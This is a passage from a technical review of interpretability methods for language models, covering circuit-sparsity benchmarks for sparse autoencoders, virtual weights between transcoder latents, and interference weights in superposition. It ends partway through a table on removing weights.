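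Cutting an edge is harder than switching off a latent, because an upstream latent may keep its edge to one downstream latent and lose its edge to another. The benchmark therefore computes each downstream latent separately. For each one, it zeroes the upstream latents that have no remaining edge to it, decodes the rest, runs the layer, encodes the result and keeps only that latent's value. The second SAE then decodes all these values together for the rest of the model. Computing one score, with 35 values of n and 50 prompts, takes about 100 minutes on a desktop-class Apple chip.

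The error in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's probabilities P for the next character and the cut model's probabilities Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_c P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c))

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge.

Other circuit evaluations replace the missing parts with something other than zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses each part's average activation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use the part's value on a contrasting input, so that it only takes values that occur in practice. Zero is a normal value for a single SAE latent, which is off most of the time. But when few edges are left, the layer's input is a vector made of only one or two latents. Such a vector may never occur when the model processes ordinary text, which could account for some of the measured error.

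### Absolute and relative scores

The area is the absolute score, and lower is better. Dividing it by the number of possible edges gives the relative score. Fillingham and colleagues report both because either can be misleading on its own. A small dictionary can get a good absolute score because it has few edges, even if all of them matter. The relative score can improve just because a dictionary has unused latents. For example, adding 512 latents that never fire to one of the dictionaries would leave the curve unchanged but double the number of possible edges, which would halve the relative score.

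For JSAEs and ordinary TopK SAEs the choice makes no difference, since both have 512 latents. These are their absolute scores across each MLP:

| Layer | TopK SAEs | JSAEs | Change with JSAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 977 | 6,860 | 602% worse |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% better |
| 2 | 157,000 | 142,000 | 9.6% better |
| 3 | 135,000 | 154,000 | 14.1% worse |

The paper reports an aggregate improvement of 8.54%, but it gets that figure by adding scores printed in different units, some in tens of thousands and some in hundreds of thousands, without converting them. After conversion, the total falls from about 348,000 to 345,000, an improvement of 1%. Each score in layers 2 and 3 has a stated uncertainty of about 6,000, more than the difference between the totals.

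The large percentage at layer 0 matters little because both scores there are tiny. The TopK score corresponds to an average divergence of 0.004 over all 262,144 edges. The loss at layer 3 is more serious.

Fillingham and colleagues tried twelve strengths of the Jacobian penalty and reported the one with the best benchmark score for each layer. This selection favours JSAEs, yet at layers 0 and 3 all twelve did worse than no penalty. They suggest that the best strength may not have been among the twelve, which seems likely at layer 0, where even the weakest penalty raised the score more than sevenfold. They also suggest that some layers may be less suited to this kind of sparsity. That fits layer 3, where stronger penalties mostly gave worse scores.

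### Why JSAEs stop at the MLP

In most transformers, a normalisation step called LayerNorm comes before the MLP. It rescales each token's vector using that vector's mean and spread, so every output number depends on every input number. For 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 small, the table of derivatives has about 600 million entries. Attention also connects different tokens, which raises the total to about 600 billion. *SCALAR* concludes that JSAE training is impractical across a whole transformer block.

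To get past LayerNorm, the team fine-tuned the toy model to use DynamicTanh, which applies an S-shaped curve to each number separately. Its table of derivatives is diagonal, so the closed form for JSAEs needs only small changes:

J_active = W_enc,y (I + W_out diag(σ′) W_in diag(h′)) W_dec,x

Here h′ contains the slopes of the DynamicTanh curve, and the identity matrix I represents the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. The formula covers the MLP, its normalisation and the bypass, but the paper's JSAE scores are for the MLP alone.

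The obstacle may be smaller than these numbers suggest. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) computes derivatives between SAE latents across whole transformer blocks without building the full table, using one forward-derivative calculation per active latent. However, these derivatives cover only effects within one token position, and a training penalty would require computing them at every step.

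### Staircase SAEs

In the team's own design, the Staircase SAE, each layer's SAE reuses the dictionaries of the layers before it and adds 512 latents, with no penalty on connections. The dictionaries therefore grow from 512 latents to 1,024 to 1,536 and so on. The idea is that many features pass through a layer unchanged. Two separately trained SAEs may split such a feature differently, creating edges between all the fragments, whereas a shared latent could connect to itself.

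All layers share one pair of encoder and decoder matrices, so the design adds only about 1.5% more parameters. Each layer has its own biases, and a strongly negative encoder bias switches off an old latent that is no longer useful. At a given layer, 55 to 75% of the active latents come from earlier dictionaries. When the team prevented later layers from adjusting the earlier latents during training, those layers almost stopped using them, and the results were worse than with ordinary SAEs.

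*SCALAR* gives aggregate improvements in the relative score of 59.67% across feedforward blocks (the MLP with its normalisation and bypass) and 63.15% across whole transformer blocks. With the units included, these become 52% and 72%. The absolute scores are much less favourable:

| Block | Possible edges, compared with TopK | Change in absolute score | Change in relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
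| Feedforward 0 | 2 times | 55% better | 78% better |
| Feedforward 1 | 2 times | 2% worse | 49% better |
| Feedforward 2 | 2 times | 7% worse | 47% better |
| Feedforward 3 | 2 times | 10% worse | 45% better |
| Transformer 0 | 2 times | 7% better | 53% better |
| Transformer 1 | 6 times | 65% worse | 73% better |
| Transformer 2 | 12 times | 107% worse | 83% better |
| Transformer 3 | 20 times | 126% worse | 89% better |

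If a Staircase pair had the same curve as a TopK pair, doubling the number of possible edges would still improve its relative score by 50%, and multiplying it by 20 would improve the score by 95%. Only the first block of each kind improves by more than this, so in the other six blocks, dividing by a larger number of possible edges accounts for the entire gain.

Some correction for size is reasonable, because a larger dictionary has more edges that could matter. But the toy model's curves all stop at 262,144 edges, even when the Staircase pair has 20 times as many, and the benchmark then divides by the full number of possible edges. The area measure of Mueller and colleagues avoids this mismatch because its curve runs from none of the edges to all of them. Someone inspecting a circuit also cares how many edges it contains, whatever share of the possible edges that is.

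The team repeated the comparison on three feedforward blocks of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The relative score improved by 38.7%, and the absolute score worsened by 22.6%. The Staircase pairs again had twice as many possible edges, so an unchanged curve would have improved the relative score by 50%. This check used only three prompts and kept at most a million of the roughly 600 million TopK edges. The absolute scores imply an average divergence of about 6 to 10 over that range. If the logarithms are natural, a model that gave all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so many of these circuits barely worked. Individual Staircase latents seemed as readable as TopK latents. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 latents of each kind, human judges preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the Staircase latent 342 times.

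The team did not test JSAEs on GPT-2 small, so the benchmark's only evidence on the Jacobian penalty comes from the character model. That is a weak basis for conclusions about models with thousands of dimensions and a vocabulary of words.

### Training one sparse code to predict the next

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) introduces S2S, a method that uses the next layer's latents as the training target. S2S first trains a sparse dictionary at each layer to predict the next layer's activation vector, with 64 latents active. It then fine-tunes the dictionaries with 32 active latents, working backwards from the output. During fine-tuning, the next layer's frozen encoder turns each predicted activation vector into latents, and training brings these close to the latents of the real vector.

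The paper measures a quantity related to connection sparsity. It computes virtual weights between the latents of neighbouring layers, then measures the share of each latent's total coupling that goes to its five strongest targets. On GPT-2 Large, this share is 54.5% for S2S and 27.2% for TopK SAEs. However, the weights leave out the biases and the choice of active latents and, as with transcoders, belong to a learned replacement for the layer. The experiments remove whole latents but never single connections, so they do not show whether the weaker couplings can be cut.

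One of the paper's controls shows that concentrated weights are easy to obtain if they do not have to reproduce the model's computation. Kaneko and colleagues trained a free linear map directly from one layer's latents to the next layer's. Averaged over eight models, it put 76.6% of the coupling on five targets, more than S2S did. Yet it predicted the next layer's latents slightly less well than copying the activation vector forward did, and using it in the model caused almost four times the output error of S2S.

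### Why the Jacobian penalty gains so little

When connections are cut, the Jacobian penalty modestly improves scores in the two middle layers and worsens them in the outer ones. Part of the reason is that the benchmark compares each cut circuit with the original model, so it also counts the SAEs' reconstruction errors. Fillingham and colleagues also ran a version that compares the cut circuit with the uncut SAE circuit. At the same penalty strengths, scores improved by 48% at layer 1 and 31% at layer 2, much more than in the first version. The layer 3 score worsened by 74%, so reconstruction errors do not explain the loss there.

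Stronger penalties lowered the second score further. At layer 2, the strongest penalty reduced it by 91% but raised the main score to more than 2.5 times its value without the penalty. A low second score can be a bad sign, because cutting latents' connections does little harm when the latents carry little information.

The TopK rule may be another reason, because the Jacobian penalty does not account for latents switching on or off. Li set single latents to zero in five public pairs of TopK SAEs and found that this changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. The latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in activations. The benchmark's cuts can also switch latents on or off. This explanation has not been tested on JSAEs, and Li's pairs span whole transformer blocks.

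The area under the curve could also hide a benefit in small circuits, where it matters most. Circuits of up to 1,000 edges, which a person might be able to study, take up only 0.4% of the edge range, while circuits with more than 131,072 edges take up half. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows that the choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. It compares an ordinary GPT-2 small with one trained to resist adversarial inputs, on a task that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence. The area under the curve favoured the ordinary model, by 0.87 to 0.60. But to recover 95% of the behaviour, the ordinary model needed 16,000 edges and the other only 2,000.

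## Virtual weights between transcoder latents

Farnik and colleagues sparsified connections that run through an MLP, so the strength of those connections can change whenever a neuron switches on or off. With transcoders, the nonlinearity is inside each latent, and the direct path from one latent to a later one runs only through the residual stream. That path involves only addition, so its strength is a single number, called the virtual weight.

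### An encoder row times a decoder column

Take a latent t in some later transcoder. It reads the direction e_t, its row of the encoder matrix, and has a bias b_t. On a token whose residual stream vector is x, its activation is

a_t = ReLU(e_t · x + b_t)

The number inside the brackets is the latent's pre-activation. If transcoders stand in for the earlier MLPs, each active latent s has added a_s d_s to x, its activation times its decoder column. The dot product of e_t with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

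e_t · x = Σ_s a_s (e_t · d_s) + contributions from the token embedding, attention and decoder biases

The virtual weight from s to t is V_st = e_t · d_s. It acts like the weight between two neurons in an ordinary network, but no matrix in the model contains it.

For example, let the stream have two dimensions, with e_t = (1, 2) and b_t = −1. The token embedding is (0, 1). Upstream latent 1 writes the direction (2, 0) and upstream latent 2 writes (1, −1), so their virtual weights to t are 1·2 + 2·0 = 2 and 1·1 + 2·(−1) = −1. The table follows the same token in two different contexts:

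| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of latents 1 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 4 |
| From the embedding | 2 | 2 |
| From latent 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| From latent 2 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 4 × (−1) = −4 |
| Bias | −1 | −1 |
| Pre-activation of t | 6 | −1 |
| Activation of t | 6 | 0 |

Adding the vectors first gives the same result. In context A, the stream is (0, 1) + (6, 0) + (1, −1) = (7, 0), and e_t · x + b_t = 7 − 1 = 6.

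Dunefsky and colleagues describe each contribution as the product of the activation a_s, which depends on the input, and the virtual weight, which is the same for every input. For SAE latents on either side of an MLP, the second factor is instead a derivative that changes with the input.

A virtual weight describes only the effect on the pre-activation. In context B, latent 1 still raises t's pre-activation by 2, but t stays off.

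### What has to stay fixed

Dunefsky and colleagues treat the LayerNorm step before each MLP as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate for each token by comparing the vector's length before and after the step. The constant is the same for every direct contribution to a latent on a given token, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But it differs between tokens, so equal activations can have different effects.

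The transcoders also make errors. The part of the MLP's output that a transcoder misses, MLP(x) − TC(x), remains in the original model's residual stream, where later encoders read it. Ameisen and colleagues include it in their graphs as an error node, which has outgoing connections but no incoming ones. With these nodes, the inputs to later latents add up correctly, but the graph does not show what caused the errors. On one prompt, a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the latents related to refusal.

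A latent s can also influence a latent t through other latents in the layers between them, and the virtual weight V_st does not include these indirect paths. If s activates m and m activates t, the strength of this path is V_sm × V_mt as long as m stays active.

### Paths through attention heads

An attention sublayer consists of several heads. Each head has an attention pattern, which sets how much a token takes from each earlier token, and a fixed OV (output-value) matrix W_OV, which determines what the head copies. When latent s is active on an earlier token, its contribution to t through one head is

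attention × a_s × (e_t · W_OV d_s)

Suppose the head in the example swaps the two coordinates and attends to the earlier token with weight ½. It turns the direction (2, 0) into (0, 2), so the fixed factor is 1·0 + 2·2 = 4, compared with 2 on the direct path. If latent 1 has activation 3 on the earlier token, it adds ½ × 3 × 4 = 6 to the pre-activation of t.

The attention pattern depends on the prompt, and it would change if the latents did. Dunefsky et al. and Ameisen et al. both freeze it at its value from the actual run. This keeps the contributions additive, but the resulting graph does not explain why the head attended where it did.

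In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that processes images and text. They write the total connection as d_sᵀ J e_t, where J is the Jacobian of the stream between the two latents with every nonlinearity frozen. J sums the direct path and all paths through attention heads. They call this product a virtual weight, but it varies with the prompt because J contains the attention patterns. Only the direct term is the same for every input, except for its LayerNorm scale.

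### The replacement model and the original

These formulas combine the original model's OV matrices and residual stream additions with the directions e_t and d_s, which come from the transcoders. The transcoders are part of the replacement model, where they take the place of the MLPs. A virtual weight thus shows how the original model's attention heads and residual stream would connect two transcoder latents. It does not show how the MLP's own matrices, W_in and W_out, produce what the latent writes, or whether they do so in the same way as the transcoder.

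Experiments on single connections can't settle this. Researchers often test a connection by changing an upstream latent in the original model and checking whether the downstream latent responds. This adds the decoder direction d_s to the residual stream and reads the stream with the encoder direction e_t, which repeats the calculation that gave the virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with attention frozen, the direct effect is "nearly forced" to match the virtual weight's prediction. The informative test is whether the change spreads to further latents and to the output as predicted, because those effects have to pass through the model's real MLPs.

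### What the weights show in GPT-2

The simplest use of the input-invariant part is to find which tokens a latent responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of a latent's encoder row with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and call the resulting list a de-embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. They reached this description without looking at any text that activates the latent.

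In a harder test, they chose latents at random from the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and tried to work out what each one detects without seeing any tokens. They could look at activations and token positions, and at anything they could compute from weights. For one latent, they took a passage on which it was strongly active at position 37, found the largest contributions to it, and then looked for what had contributed to those. Their reconstruction went as follows:

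- On token 37 itself, the contributing first-layer latents had de-embeddings made up of variants of the semicolon.
- On token 36, a first-layer latent had years such as 1973 and 1967 at the top of its list.
- On token 35, the contribution came from a latent in the seventh layer. Its strongest virtual weights came from two first-layer latents, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English ones.
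- On token 31, a latent read an opening bracket.

They guessed that the latent detects semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activate it most include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

This result is impressive, but it relied on activations as well as weights. Dunefsky and colleagues used activations to choose which latents to examine, then used the weights to find what those latents respond to. First-layer latents also tend to respond to single tokens, so anyone who knows which ones are active can nearly reconstruct the text. The researchers therefore ran six stricter studies in which they could not use the activations of first-layer latents on a prompt.

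Dunefsky and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 37. Earlier work had traced this behavior to the MLP in the eleventh layer and one attention head in the tenth. They ran all 100 versions of the prompt and picked the latents in that MLP whose activations varied most. They then computed the virtual weights from first-layer latents through that head to these latents. The first-layer latents with the strongest weights included some that respond to two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the vocabulary's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The three most variable MLP latents each respond to a range of years and make later years more likely.

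With fewer than 24 latents left on, the transcoder reproduced the behaviour better than the same number of MLP neurons. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply, because that latent raised all years equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model on this task, so the readable account its latents give of the behaviour is incomplete.

### Global weights in larger models

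Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold across all prompts, which they call global weights. A latent of their cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, so its virtual weight to t adds up everything it has written before t reads:

V_st = e_t · Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} d_s,ℓ

Here ℓ_s and ℓ_t are the layers at which the two latents read, and d_s,ℓ is the direction that s writes at layer ℓ.

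They found the results mostly hard to understand. For example, one latent in their 18-layer test model makes the model more likely to name a game, but many of the latents connected to it by the largest virtual weights had no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference, because millions of latents share one residual stream and two latents can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active together. The direct weights also leave out everything that passes through attention.

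The weights were much easier to interpret on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents active on at least ten of them, which left 2,931 latents in the 18-layer model. A plot covering all the problems can show exactly which pairs of numbers activate each latent. Most of the remaining connections made sense in light of these plots. For example, latents that promote answers ending in 5 receive input from latents for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

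The additive form of the pre-activation helps explain why the 6 + 9 latents exist. Suppose a latent read the two numbers directly and had to be active exactly when they add up to 5. Its pre-activation p would be a sum of one term for each number, so

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive, and the latent would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. The replacement model therefore needs an intermediate step with latents for particular combinations, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table latents. They found these latents in both the 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

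### Weighting by co-activation

A narrow task is not always available. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also tried multiplying each virtual weight by a statistic of how active the two latents are together. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average contribution of s on tokens where t is active, counting all other tokens as zero:

ERA_st = E[1(a_t > 0) a_s] × V_st

E is an average over a large sample of text, and 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when t is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often have several unrelated meanings, so a second version gives more weight to tokens on which t is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

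TWERA_st = (E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t]) × V_st

Suppose t is active on ten tokens out of 1,000, each time with strength 2. Four upstream latents are connected to it:

| Upstream latent | Virtual weight | Activation on the ten tokens | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 3 on all ten | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| Q | 1 | 3 on one, otherwise 0 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| R | 4 | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −4 | always 0, because S switches t off | 0 | 0 |

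The connection from R disappears, as intended, because R never affects t in this sample. When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the game latent's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. Connections to another game latent and to a latent for ultimate frisbee stayed among the top ones, and many unrelated connections dropped out.

But the connection from S disappears too, although S may be the most important influence on t. No statistic based on joint activity can distinguish a latent that reliably suppresses another from one that is unrelated to it. The statistics also reorder the remaining connections. P had the smallest virtual weight but ends up first, and Ameisen and colleagues likewise found that many extremely small virtual weights in their model had large TWERA values. The order then mostly reflects which latents occur together in the sample, which one could find without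 the weights. Another sample of text could give another order, so TWERA lacks the input invariance that made virtual weights attractive.

### Describing latents with WeightLens

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, criticise TWERA for this dependence on data and propose a method called WeightLens that needs no dataset. It assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is far stronger than the others. WeightLens processes the layers in order and describes each latent in three steps:

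1. Compute the latent's de-embedding and keep only tokens whose scores are extreme, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model.
2. Compute the virtual weights from all earlier latents, keep those more than 3 standard deviations out, and add the tokens that already describe those latents.
3. Feed each candidate token to the model on its own and drop it if the latent stays off.

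The last step is essential, but it runs the model, so WeightLens does not rely on weights alone. For example, one latent in the 21st layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all", but its top de-embedding tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The second step finds "all" because the latent has a very strong virtual weight from a latent two layers earlier that responds directly to that word.

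WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8% of latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Golimblevskaia and colleagues then scored the Gemma descriptions, about 250 per layer, with the help of a language model. They compared them with two sets of descriptions that language models had written after seeing texts on which the latents are strongly active. One set comes from Neuronpedia, a public website, and the other from a method called MaxAct*. These are averages over the ten layers they report, on a scale where 1 is best:

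| Score | What it measures | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether new texts written from the description activate the latent | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | Whether the latent is more active on existing texts that fit the description | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | Whether the latent is active only on such texts | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the latent changes how often the concept appears in the output | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

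WeightLens names tokens that activate the latent, which explains its good score for clarity. It scores worse on purity because it often misses other things that activate the latent. For example, one latent in Gemma's fourth layer responds mainly to code that draws plots. It has a strong virtual weight from a latent for "plots" and "plotted", but WeightLens discards those words because they do not activate it without the surrounding code. WeightLens keeps "receptor" in the description because that word does activate it.

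WeightLens fails mainly on latents that depend on context, which are most common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Only about six latents are active per token in Gemma's 13th layer, yet few of them have valid tokens, and most respond to very specific patterns. Descriptions based on texts are also poor for the latents where WeightLens fails. WeightLens therefore works best on latents that are easy to describe anyway, and is little help with those that combine information from several tokens. Combining information this way is much of what the middle layers of a language model have to do.

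### Attention scores as pairs of features

Attention patterns are the largest part of the computation that these methods freeze. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the approach to explain them. Before a final normalisation called softmax, a head's attention score from a token q to an earlier token k is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

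where W_QK is a fixed matrix of the head. If an SAE rewrites both vectors as sums of active latents with decoder directions v, multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair of latents, plus terms for biases and errors:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + …

The factor in brackets is again a fixed weight, but it now applies to a pair of latents that act together, one on each token. If 100 latents are active on each token, a single score has 10,000 such terms.

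Kamath and colleagues tried this on a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". A graph with frozen attention shows only that the model copied the name. The pairs show that the heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the latents for names of aunts and uncles from the "Sally" side of these heads' scores, the model stopped copying and predicted common aunt names instead.

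The terms explain the attention score but not the final attention pattern, because softmax normalizes scores across tokens, and a token may receive high attention only because the others scored low. Kamath and colleagues chose to use SAEs on the residual stream because the number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder latents, and an SAE at every layer breaks these paths into single steps. But the steps through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so the method loses the fixed weights that transcoders provided there.

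For some heads, the weights between pairs of latents agree with the eigenvalues of the original matrix, W_QK, which can be computed without a dictionary. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others that do so when they clash. The weights are mostly positive in the first kind of head and mostly negative in the second. Kamath and colleagues found the same difference in the eigenvalues.

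## Interference weights and attempts to remove them

Anthropic's 18-layer test model had latents that were individually readable, but most of the virtual weights between them made no sense. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even a perfect set of features would not fix this, because the model writes and reads features through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. The feature directions therefore overlap, which gives many pairs of features a nonzero virtual weight that serves no useful function. Researchers call these "interference weights", and they call the squeezing of many connections into a small space "weight superposition".

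### Why perfect features still leave interference

Suppose three upstream latents write to a two-dimensional stream along directions 120 degrees apart, and three downstream latents read along the same directions. Each downstream latent should copy one upstream latent, so the ideal weights are 1 between matching latents and 0 elsewhere. The dot products of the directions give something else:

| | upstream 1 | upstream 2 | upstream 3 |
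|---|---|---|---|
| **downstream 1** | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| **downstream 2** | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| **downstream 3** | −½ | −½ | 1 |

When only upstream latent 1 is active, at strength 1, the pre-activations are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the two negative errors to zero. When latents 1 and 2 are both active, the pre-activations are ½, ½ and −1, so both copies have half strength.

No other choice of directions would give the ideal table. A table of virtual weights is the product of an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix, so its rank can't exceed the number of dimensions, d. The ideal table for copying n latents has rank n. If every latent has a weight of exactly 1 to its own copy, the average square of all the other weights is at least

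(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

In the example this is ¼, the square of ½. For 32,000 latents in 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.00097, which corresponds to a typical weight of 0.031.

Random directions do about as well as this limit. In 1,000 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. A latent would therefore have a small nonzero weight to almost all of the 32,000 latents in another dictionary. About 50 of these weights would exceed 0.1 by chance, so a real connection of that strength would be hard to distinguish from them.

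Interference from the small weights also adds up. If 32 unrelated latents are active at strength 1, their contributions have random signs and typically sum to √32 × 0.032, or about 0.18. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives a general rule: k active features in d dimensions cause interference of order √(k/d). The residual stream accumulates what every layer writes, so twelve layers with 32 active latents each would raise the noise to about 0.62. A downstream latent's bias can filter out some of this noise, but it then filters out weak signals too.

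Interference also builds up inside weight matrices. Chris Olah described this in a short note on weight superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). The note starts from ideal weights between features and works out what becomes of them when both layers are in superposition. A real connection of strength 1 from feature i to feature j also shows up as a virtual weight from feature k to feature l, with strength

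(x_i · x_k)(y_j · y_l)

where the x's are directions in the upstream layer and the y's are directions in the downstream one. With overlaps of 0.03, a pair that shares one end with the real connection picks up a weight of 0.03, and a pair that shares neither end picks up only 0.001. But every virtual weight collects such contributions from all the connections in the matrix. If 32,000 latents each have ten real connections of strength 1, and a single matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers stores them all, the contributions add up to about √320,000 × 0.001 ≈ 0.57. That is more than half the strength of a real connection.

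### Known answers in a toy model

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied small networks for which they knew the right weights, and asked readers to treat the results as very preliminary. Their first network squeezes 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

Here the ideal virtual weights are again 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the observed weights are the entries of U = WᵀW.

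Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the observed weight minus the ideal weight. The second is based on the change in loss, ΔL, when a single virtual weight is set to zero. The weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same. The definitions can give different results. For example, if the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7, the interference is −0.3 under the first definition, but the whole 0.7 is real under the second.

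When the researchers retrained the network from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, reported a similar pattern in the weights from SAE latents to output tokens across two separately trained models. This similarity was an early hint that real models have interference weights too.

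The first network is too easy in one respect, because its real weights are larger than the rest and a simple threshold would find them. In the language model, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) had real and interfering weights of similar sizes. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a second network, which has to imitate

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

through a bottleneck of 16 dimensions. Both x and y have 128 entries. The matrix A consists of eight blocks of 16 features, with about a tenth of the entries in each block nonzero, so only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are real. The researchers found it hard to get this behaviour, and they could not make all the features they wanted persist when they trained the network to convergence.

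They then compared ΔL with measures that take less compute, including the size of the weight, how often both features are active, and the co-activation scores ERA and TWERA. Such a measure is necessary in practice because ten million latents have 10¹⁴ possible pairs. These measures were imperfect at identifying individual real weights, but did much better when judged by how much of the total loss effect they captured, because the weights they missed mostly mattered little.

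Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, pointed out that testing weights one at a time ignores the effect of removing many together. They rebuilt the second network, with the matrix that compresses the input frozen, and learned a ranking of all the virtual weights. Each training step picks a random number of weights to keep, partly suppresses the others, and adjusts the ranking to lower the loss, so that one ranking works at every level of sparsity. This ranking recovered the real connections far better than the measures that take little compute. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the intact network, so in this toy case the deleted weights were collectively harmful.

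Even the largest weights can be interference. In another toy model, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features, and the two sets were never active at the same time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set and included very large negative values. A network can tolerate strong interference between features that are never active together, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect latents that were never active together across millions of tokens.

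### Effectiveness and helpfulness in a small language model

Turner and colleagues looked for interference in a trained transformer small enough to test in detail. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so the virtual weights between its parts are the same on every input. A transcoder with 4,096 latents replaces the MLP, and a separate correction makes up for the transcoder's errors. Writing out all the connections between tokens, positions, latents and output tokens turns the 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

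The paths from input tokens to output tokens are especially informative because their features are the tokens themselves rather than entries in a learned dictionary, so a bad SAE can't be the cause of an odd weight. For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data.

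Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. For a weight w from a source with activation s to output token j, with probability p_j, effectiveness is

½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where E is the average over a large sample of text. This formula approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. Suppose the source is active at strength 1. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.08, ten thousand times more.

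Helpfulness also depends on which token actually comes next, written t:

E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + s w · 1(j = t)]

The last factor is 1 when j is the correct token and 0 otherwise. With the weight of 1 and the probability of 20%, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 when another token comes next and raises it by 0.865 when j does. The weight therefore helps on average if j comes next more than 13.5% of the time. "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight between them can only do harm, but it does little because the other paths make "utions" very unlikely. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked those weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second.

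Weights into a transcoder latent need more care, because removing a negative weight might switch on an inactive latent. Turner and colleagues recompute the latent's activation without the weight, which catches suppression that ERA and TWERA miss. But their method removes one weight at a time, so it can overlook suppression when either of two other latents is enough to keep the latent off.

Sometimes the raw weights are easy to read. A latent for Chinese text has its largest weights to the pieces of Chinese characters that it predicts, and those weights are helpful. A latent for the ends of French words, by contrast, has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves the weights to Arabic tokens down the list, but helpful and harmful weights remain mixed among the more effective ones.

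The effects of several large weights can also cancel. One latent responds to newlines in repeated blocks of code, but its largest positive weights from the direct input come from positions in the text. Positions also affect it through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way, so they hardly change its total input. Someone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the latent detects positions.

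### How much can be removed

Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text. The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss, in nats |
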